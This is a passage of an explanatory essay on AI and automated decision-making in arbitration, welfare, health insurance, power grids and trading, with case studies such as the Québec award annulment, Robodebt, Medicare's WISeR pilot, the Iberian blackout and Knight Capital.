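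A court in Québec can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the home's argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful. Sheehan still annulled the award because he concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result. Every authority the arbitrator relied on for his own reasoning was fictitious, and the case numbers he gave led to unrelated decisions. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, reproduces the relevant passages in translation. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award over AI drafting before.

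The new arbitrator could well reach the same result, since Québec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. The invented cases show that the first arbitrator didn't check his sources, but he might have made the decision himself and used AI only to write the reasons. In Sheehan's view, the award would not necessarily have been valid even then. He drew on earlier judgments which held that decision-makers often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. By that reasoning, an arbitrator who has AI write the reasons also delegates part of the decision.

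The same point counts against any procedure that gives a human a finished draft, including the AAA's. But the judgment starts from the parties' right to the decision-maker and procedure they chose, and people who use the AAA's service have agreed to an AI draft. Sheehan also thought an award drafted with AI might survive if the AI's part was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

Excessive reliance on AI will be harder to prove in future. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect it without glaring signs such as invented citations. An arbitrator who uses a more accurate model and reads nothing would leave no such signs. The AAA's guidance for arbitrators includes a duty to disclose AI use, which depends on the arbitrator's honesty but applies even when the software makes no mistakes.

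### Rules for public courts

In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that encourages courts to use AI widely but forbids it to replace the judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only as a reference. They must make the decision themselves and remain responsible for it, and people who use the courts may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The Canadian Judicial Council has a similar rule, cited by Sheehan, that no judge may delegate a decision to an assistant or a computer program, whatever its abilities. The EU's AI Act instead classes AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk.

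The Chinese and Canadian rules settle who is responsible for a judgment, but a judge can formally comply by signing whatever the software drafts. Neither rule sets a minimum for how much of the file the judge must read first.

Estonia's justice ministry stated in February 2022 that the country had no project to replace human judges, for small claims or anything else, and no ambition to start one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps in court cases. Estonia is often named as the country that went further, and in March 2019 *Wired* reported that the ministry wanted a "robot judge" for contract disputes of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. The ministry called that article misleading. The article therefore isn't evidence that such a court works, or that one failed.

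### Cost, consistency and reasons

The best argument for letting AI make some legal decisions is that some people now get no decision at all. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* points out that cheaper arbitration could stop parties from dropping claims, or settling them badly, because of the cost. The AAA's service does rather little for the smallest claims, because its $2,500 cost is 21% of what the drywall subcontractor wants, though the award can make the builder pay that cost. Garfield handles smaller claims, but every contested one still needs a judge. Small claims in England and Wales already took about 50 weeks on average to reach trial in early 2025, and software that makes claiming easier will lengthen that wait unless more cases settle.

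A debtor who can't afford legal advice and ignores the letters may lose by default. Software that makes claims cheaper for creditors to file, without also helping debtors, could therefore leave more people with a judgment against them and no hearing.

A second argument is consistency. Human arbitrators can disagree about identical questions, and the Québec court heard that another arbitrator had decided the same point about the deadline differently. Software can apply one reading to every case, which makes results easier to predict. A wrong reading would then affect every case, though, and a system that has learned from 1,500 past awards may also have learned their mistakes. The operator can test software for bias by running a case again with the parties' names or roles exchanged, which wouldn't work with a human arbitrator who remembers the first run.

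People do not always want consistency from a judge. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o, now an old model, an imaginary war-crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The model followed the precedent however sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had been swayed more by sympathy than by precedent. People who think judges should apply the law as written will prefer the model's behaviour, while those who think judges should soften a harsh rule in a deserving case will prefer the judges'. However, judges swayed by sympathy may favour a likeable defendant over a deserving one.

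Written reasons are supposed to guard against bad decisions, because the loser can show them to a higher court. An AI can produce reasons in seconds, but they may not reflect what led it to the result. An appeal court can still test whether they support the decision, as it does with a human judge's reasons. Arbitration offers little of this protection, whether a person or an AI writes the award, because courts will enforce even a legally doubtful award. The case for letting AI decide first is therefore stronger where a full appeal to a person is available and affordable.

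### Whether the loser is owed a human

People who believe a losing party is owed a human decision-maker usually argue that a person can listen, can make an exception when a rule gives a cruel result, and can answer for the decision afterwards. Sheehan added that the public may lose confidence in justice if it believes an opaque machine made the decision.

Suppose the subcontractor and the builder go further than the AAA allows and agree, after their dispute begins, that the AI's award will be final, with no human involved. Both could afford an ordinary arbitration but prefer the cheaper AI one. The AI finds an email in which the site manager approved the extra work, and the builder loses $12,000.

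The builder can't easily complain that nobody considered its case, because the AI processed every page and the builder confirmed the summary. Mercy matters little in a dispute between two companies over an email. A human arbitrator's concern for their reputation would offer some protection, but under the AAA's rules the builder couldn't sue that person or call them to testify. Most importantly, if the right to a human arbitrator belongs to the builder, the builder can give it up, just as the two companies could have agreed to split the difference or toss a coin.

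The public's interest is harder to waive. If the builder refuses to pay, the subcontractor will ask a court to enforce the award, and a state may reasonably decline to use force to carry out a decision that no person made. French law already reserves the arbitrator's role in domestic cases for natural persons. But courts enforce human arbitrators' awards without asking whether the reasoning was sound. They mainly check that the parties got the procedure they agreed to, as the builder and subcontractor did here.

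In this dispute, the claim to a human decision-maker is too weak to justify forbidding the AI, but the builder has a good claim to some remedy for a gross mistake. If the AI had overlooked a second email withdrawing the approval, a right to correct typing and arithmetic errors would not help the builder. Letting either side ask a person to reopen the case might protect losers better than requiring a person to sign every award, especially if the signer rarely changes anything.

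All of this depends on both sides having a real choice. Quinn Emanuel note that parties can agree to the AI arbitrator in advance, but if the AAA extends it to employment disputes, that agreement could be a clause in a contract that a new employee signs without reading. A defendant in a criminal trial, a parent in a custody case or a person facing an automated welfare decision hasn't chosen the procedure. The builder's consent doesn't justify using AI to decide their cases, and their claim to a human decision-maker keeps most of its strength.

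## Welfare and insurance decisions

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 current and former welfare recipients between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. A computer calculated many of these debts from annual tax records, and no official checked them before the notices went out. The recipients had not chosen this procedure, and it took more than four years to stop it.

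### How Robodebt created debts

Welfare payments in Australia depended on a recipient's earnings in each fortnight, so recipients reported them every two weeks. The tax office usually had only the yearly total each employer had paid them. When the two records disagreed, officials at the Department of Human Services used to ask the recipient or the employer for payslips before claiming any money back. They handled about 20,000 cases a year this way.

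Under Robodebt, the department's computer compared the records and sent the recipient a letter, sometimes to an old address, asking for an explanation of any difference. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It then recalculated each payment as if the person had earned that amount, and treated the difference as a debt. Recipients now had to find payslips that officials used to look for, sometimes for jobs held as far back as 2010. At its height, the system began about 20,000 cases a week, as many as officials had once handled in a year.

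Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She reports her income correctly and receives A$7,150 in total, which is what she is owed.

The tax office's record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would be A$100 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

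Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But as a social policy researcher explained in The Conversation, many people on benefits don't work steady full-time hours, and students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, which is simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, so it is not evidence of how well modern AI would assess a welfare claim. A far more capable system would also have failed if it had only annual figures and had to treat them as fortnightly ones. The main lesson is about the authority the government gave the software, which could start a debt claim against a person without proof, and faster than anyone could correct its mistakes.

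### Warnings, findings and repayments

Robodebt began with a pilot in 2015, and the government expanded it in later budgets without first checking that the debts were correct. Comparing a few hundred of them with payslips would have exposed the problem. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation, and that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016.

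Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous individual appeals in which tribunal members rejected income averaging. The department could accept defeat in those cases and keep using the method on everyone else. It did not appeal the decisions to a higher level, where a ruling would have carried more weight, and the tribunal did not publish them. Individual appeals can correct only one person's debt at a time, which is slow when a computer repeats the same mistake thousands of times a week.

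In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It heard from the mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison denied this. The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules.

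The New Daily (2023) reported that the department had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Under a class action settlement in 2020, the government repaid most of that money, dropped other demands and paid A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and up to A$73.5 million for administration and legal costs, according to SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. If the roughly 125,000 people mentioned in AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* share the A$475 million, they will receive an average of about A$3,800.

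SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The refunds, compensation and costs add up to only about A$1.4 billion, so the higher figure probably includes debts the government cancelled.

### German and European limits

Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a specific law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. An authority could therefore use software to charge a fee from a published table, but not to decide whether hardship justified waiving the fee. A separate provision for social benefits is looser, allowing full automation unless something about the case gives an official reason to handle it personally.

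Robodebt's calculation would have passed Germany's discretion test, because dividing annual income by 26 requires no judgment. The requirement for a specific law might have helped more, since the government would have had to defend averaging in parliament. German authorities must also consider facts a person raises that the automated procedure would miss, such as having earned a year's income in six months. But this duty helps only people who receive the letter and understand what is wrong.

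European data protection law applies a different test, based on how much a human contributes to the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. According to European regulators' guidance, a decision still counts as solely automated if a human only signs it as a formality.

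In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided the rule because it did not grant loans, and the bank could have avoided it because an employee made the final decision.

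Under this ruling, the credit agency's duties depend partly on how its customers behave. A bank relies heavily on the score if it rejects nearly everyone below a certain level, but not if it often lends to such people. An agency selling the same score to both kinds of bank would need to know how each one uses it. The ruling is still useful well beyond credit, because its test is which step settles the outcome, whatever the formal division of work.

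### California's rule for insurers

California allows health insurers' software to approve medical care but not to refuse it. Under the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, AI that reviews whether treatment is medically necessary may not deny, delay or change care on that basis. Only a doctor or another licensed professional with relevant expertise can do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically and let the state inspect it.

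The rule is one-sided because a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. The rule also lets insurers automate most of the work if most requests are straightforward.

California's law doesn't apply to the federal Medicare programme, but a Medicare pilot in six other states has a similar restriction. The pilot's first year provides some evidence of how the restriction works when the company doing the review profits from refusals.

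### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Doctors in traditional Medicare have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) changed this in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for some treatments, including steroid injections for back pain. For these treatments, a doctor can either ask a private company for approval in advance or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies use AI to assess requests, but a licensed clinician must make the final decision on every refusal.

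The contractors that normally pay Medicare's bills must follow the company's decision. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, therefore concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Like the court in the SCHUFA case, the audit office looked at whose assessment determined the outcome.

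Terzo (2026) reports in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* that the companies earn up to 20% of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, cuts payments to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A company also loses its fee if a patient wins an appeal.

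That second safeguard depends on how many people appeal. In the private plans known as Medicare Advantage, patients or doctors challenged only about one refusal in ten in 2024, and won about four in five of those appeals, according to an earlier article that Terzo cites. If WISeR followed the same pattern, a company that earned $200 for each refusal would lose that fee in about 8% of cases and still average $184 per refusal. The refusals that nobody challenged might have been overturned much less often on appeal, but the company keeps its fee for those even if they were wrong.

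The companies were supposed to answer ordinary requests within three days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that on 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the company in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. One request elsewhere in the programme waited 83 days. In Washington State, hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. A rule about refusals gives little protection against delays, because a patient who is still waiting has no refusal to appeal. California's ban on AI delaying care addresses the problem more directly, though it does not guarantee that the insurer employs enough clinicians.

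EFF says two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo gives 5,944, also for two companies and three months. Either total may include some patients more than once, because doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. EFF also reports that Virtix, the company in Washington, refused more requests than it approved during that period.

The best evidence on the programme's effect is a comparison with other states. Over the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The differences shrank after the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior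 authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of other services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data also include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients could be larger.

The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The programme pays companies to reduce treatment, but a reduction cannot yet be counted as a success. Independent doctors could find out by reviewing a random sample of refused and abandoned requests and following what happened to the patients.

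Congress could still end the pilot. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, although the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026. Planning documents from 2025 list cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services CMS might add later.

### When software may approve but not refuse

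Automatic approval is vulnerable to fraud. Software that looks at each request separately may approve 300 nearly identical requests from one clinic, a pattern that a person might notice. Dishonest applicants can also vary their answers until the software approves them. An insurer can limit the damage by capping the value of automatic approvals, reviewing a random sample afterwards, and sending unusual patterns to investigators. Flagging unusual patterns may delay some honest requests, so the insurer still needs people to clear them quickly.

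The rule can save money even when some approvals are wrong. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests and software approves 7,000 immediately, leaving 3,000 for clinicians. If a clinician's review costs $50, the insurer saves $350,000 compared with having clinicians review every request. If 2% of the automatic approvals are wrong, and each wrong approval wastes $1,000 that a clinician's review would have saved, the insurer loses $140,000. The saving disappears if the error rate reaches 5%, which could happen if people learn that the software is easy to fool.

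Innovaccer, the WISeR company in Ohio, briefly planned an extreme version of this rule. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request until the system was ready. This would have protected patients from wrong refusals, but the review would have added only paperwork. For a patient in pain, it was still a sensible fallback, because the pilot was meant to save money and Medicare had paid for these treatments without advance approval the year before.

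An approval can harm the person who receives it. A patient approved for an unnecessary neck operation risks injury. In welfare, a mistaken approval can become a debt when the agency discovers the error, and by then the recipient may have spent the money on rent. An agency that lets software approve claims should bear the cost of the software's mistakes when the recipient was honest, because otherwise automatic approval can simply postpone the harm.

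The restriction on refusals works only if the clinician reviews each case carefully. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor cannot consider a patient's medical history in that time. A computer had flagged the claims as not matching Cigna's criteria, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered inexpensive tests and did not block treatment because it took place after patients had received care, but patients could still get a bill.

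Review in Texas seems to have been more substantial. Cohere Health, the WISeR company there, approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians approved more than half of the requests that had not passed the first time. Some of these may have lacked only a document, so the figures don't show how often the AI was wrong. But without the physicians, many more patients would probably have been left without approval.

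Regulators could ask every insurer for these figures and for the share of refusals reversed on appeal. They could also test reviewers by planting among the proposed refusals some requests that clearly deserve approval.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found little evidence behind most of them. People often can't provide the oversight these policies require, as the experiments on automation bias also showed with doctors. Yet the promise of a human decision can reassure the public about software that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who signed the decision instead of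 the officials who chose the system.

Robodebt supports part of this argument. If the government had required an official to sign every debt notice, the official would probably have checked that the software had followed the averaging policy, found that it had, and signed. Before 2015, recipients' real protection was that officials looked for payslips, and requiring a signature would not have restored that check.

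Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it would have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all and that its planned form of human oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject it.

One reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several, including slowing a process down and giving the affected person someone who can answer for the decision. Slowness mattered in Australia, where the old investigators could have harmed only about 20,000 people in a year even if they had made as many mistakes per case as the software. But an agency could get the same benefit by limiting how many notices its software may send, without pretending that anyone had checked them.

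Another reply is that agencies will use these systems whether or not oversight rules exist, so weak human review is better than none. This is persuasive for refusals in Texas, where review appears to have changed many outcomes. It is much weaker where reviewers have a second per case, because their signature adds almost no protection and may discourage the person from appealing. Under Green's proposal, agencies could still use human review, but they would have to test it first.

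Review by elected representatives also has limits. The audit office found that the government should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect, which would have given legislators a chance to object in advance. But the Senate later voted on repeal along party lines, so an earlier vote might have revealed little about whether WISeR's reviews were accurate. Green's demand for evidence would probably have been the more useful half of his proposal. Under it, CMS would have had to show before the launch that clinicians caught the software's wrong refusals and that the companies could answer on time. In April 2026, three months after WISeR began, Innovaccer was still developing and testing parts of its system.

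## Power grids, data centres and stock exchanges

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim they refused, too little time to review it. On a power grid or a stock exchange, a machine may finish acting within that second, so nobody can approve each action first. Engineers and regulators instead set limits on the machines beforehand and build automatic stops for when something goes wrong.

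### How a grid disconnects its customers

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. The current alternates at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles a second, in North America and at 50 Hz in Europe. When a big power station fails, the remaining generators suddenly have to carry too much load, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, they disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out a whole region.

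Grids prevent this by cutting off some of their customers. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect a circuit when it drops below a set value. One group of neighbourhoods might lose power at 59.3 Hz, and another at 59.0 Hz if the fall continues. Nobody approves the cut, and the customers get no warning.

*Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a binding standard, authorises this. It comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid rules. Regional planners must design a scheme that can handle a shortage of up to 25% of demand, as when customers want 10,000 megawatts (MW) and generators supply only 7,500 MW. In simulations, the frequency must stay within set limits for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

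Planners must repeat the simulations at least every five years. If part of the grid breaks away and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays, planners have a year to assess how the scheme performed. If they find deficiencies, they must reassess the design within two years of the event. This slow schedule suits a rule that stays the same between reviews, but a controller retrained every month would need new evidence far more often.

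A relay takes one measurement and can do one thing, so an engineer can say in advance how it will respond to any frequency. A learned controller could combine thousands of measurements and choose which circuits to cut, which might leave fewer homes without power. But its response would depend on its training data, and real frequency collapses are too rare to provide many examples. A correct response to one set of readings would also be weak evidence that it would respond correctly to a slightly different set.

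### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

Fixed rules fail when an emergency differs from the one their designers planned for. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout for more than 20 years. The blackout did not involve AI. Excessive voltage caused it, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), an investigation led by European grid operators and regulators.

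At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada. About 20 seconds later, another 1,655 MW disconnected elsewhere in Spain. Many of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss raised it further, which made more generators disconnect. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

The loss of generation also pulled the frequency down to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and the relays began disconnecting customers. This load shedding is the right response to a shortage of power, but it also leaves transmission lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. A Spanish government report covered by Enlit found that load shedding may have added to the surge. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said its defences activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

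The generators' protection systems made things worse. Disconnecting at high voltage prevents damage to a generator's equipment, but each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest, according to Modern Power Systems. Some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the legal threshold. Even correct settings can be dangerous if thousands of machines share them, and testing one generator at a time won't reveal this.

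Spain's operators had to manually connect devices called shunt reactors to lower the voltage. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and that manual switching was too slow to add the rest. It recommends updating the automatic defences to handle fast changes in voltage. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

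Large customers can also react in the same way. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power at almost the same time. Much of their equipment was set to switch over after three dips within a minute. This protected the computers but left the grid with far more generation than it needed, and staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand.

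The regulator, NERC, issued its first formal alert after the incident in September 2025 (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). The following April, almost two years after the fault, it drafted a stronger alert telling grid companies to change how they model, monitor and control large computing loads (NERC, 2026). Data centres were expanding quickly during this time.

### AI in the control room

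Grid operators have mostly given AI work that is slow enough for a person to still make the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives staff recommendations in real time. California's operator began with requests to take a power line or generator out of service for maintenance. Its staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that operators would keep "final decision authority" and the AI's suggestions would remain advisory.

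Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built that tool, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it was in daily use by mid-2026. California's operator receives more than 700 new requests a day for much of the western United States. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or three to four minutes each. Each night, the AI analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work.

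The reviewers' formal authority hasn't changed, but they may look less carefully at requests the AI did not flag, as the British mammogram readers did with unmarked cancers. Khuhro reports the tool's speed but not how many problems it misses. When an audience asked about missed events, the tool's users and developers pointed to comparisons with older methods and to the human reviewers as a second check.

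*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US energy department is paying for tools that would support grid operators during live events. Poor records are an obstacle to wider use of AI. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. Without such a record, a utility could not properly investigate the system's part in a blackout.

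According to Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity standards contain nothing for or against AI. The EU's AI Act classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. More detailed advice came in December 2025, when nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers the use of AI in machines that monitor or control physical equipment, from dams to factory lines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart.

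The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A plant should test an AI system on separate equipment before connecting it to live machinery, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or staff. Staff should practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, so that they keep the skills to run the plant without the AI.

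This advice is sensible, but it is voluntary, and each owner chooses the thresholds. Some decisions also take a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to be involved. For those, the guidance effectively favours conventional automation with a narrow, tested response, or AI that works within limits it cannot change.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google gave an AI system control of its data-centre cooling in two stages. In 2016 the AI recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and staff carried them out. Google tested the system in a working data centre with the recommendations switched on and off, according to ACHR News' *Machine Learning Reduces Google Data Center Cooling Bill* (2016). Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. The site's total overhead, meaning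 all the energy that doesn't reach the computers, fell by 15%.

Staff found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. According to Cooling Post, every five minutes the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the most efficient combination that meets its safety constraints. That makes 288 decisions a day, and a person who spent two minutes reviewing each one would need more than nine and a half hours a day at every site.

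The system had eight safety mechanisms, according to ITOps Times. The AI discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. It checked the rest against constraints the operators had written, and the data centre's local control system then checked them against its own. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the automatic rules that had run it before. This is a strong fallback because it works at once and doesn't require staff to run the plant by hand.

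Energy savings under direct AI control rose from about 12% to around 30% over nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. Google attributed the rise to additional training data. It kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for reliability. These are Google's own figures, and the 30% is not directly comparable to the 40% in 2016 because the two come from different tests.

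Later results from other buildings were more modest. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, reported savings of 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites. Cooling is also a relatively low-risk task to delegate, because temperatures usually change over minutes, which gives the local controls time to respond, and poor settings mostly waste electricity.

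### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Stock markets allow much less time. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

In a joint report that September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described what happened next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The reselling raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes,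 whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

At 2:45 p.m. an automatic check at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and its price began to recover. But many firms' programs for trading individual shares had paused themselves because prices were moving so sharply. With few real buyers or sellers left, some orders matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares in well-known companies sold for a cent or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' earlier values.

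Others have disputed how much of the crash the large sale explains. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Whatever started the fall, the regulators' account of the shares shows that each firm that paused was following a reasonable precaution, but together they removed most of the market.

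The failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, involved only one firm. Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, a technician installed new order-handling software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived there, the old function kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

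In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, and within days the firm needed investors to rescue it.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same mistake. An off-switch would have helped more than trying to diagnose the fault, because staff could have used it without understanding what was wrong.

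### Limits before the order, stops after it

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. An SEC rule adopted after the Flash Crash already required brokers to have automatic controls on their exposure. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under that rule.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
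|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order would break the broker's credit or capital limit, or its price or size looks wrong | The broker's system rejects it |
| Price band | A share reaches a set distance from its recent average price, 5% for most large companies | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at 7% or 13% for most of the day, and closure until the next day at 20% |
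| Off-switch | A firm or an exchange activates it, or a preset limit does | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones |

European rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have such an off-switch since 2018.

Under these controls, a risk manager decides how large a position the program may build, how much it may lose, and who can raise those limits, but doesn't approve individual trades. A $2 million limit would have stopped Knight's orders within moments, whichever fault had caused them. It would work equally well on a program that had learned its strategy from data, as long as the program could not alter the limit. For the same reason, Google's local control system, which is separate from the AI, makes the final check.

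Limits of this kind are a good substitute for prior review when harm adds up through many small actions, but they are weaker when one permitted action can do serious damage. A broker knows how much it can lose before its limit applies, but if a grid operator lets an AI open any single circuit, opening just one might start a cascade of failures. The operator would have to test combinations of actions and grid conditions as well as count the actions.

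### When a stop does harm

An off-switch prevents new trades but does not undo old ones. If Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have had to sell the shares it had bought, at whatever price it could get. Stopping a program can also increase risk if it has bought one asset but not yet sold another to offset the first.

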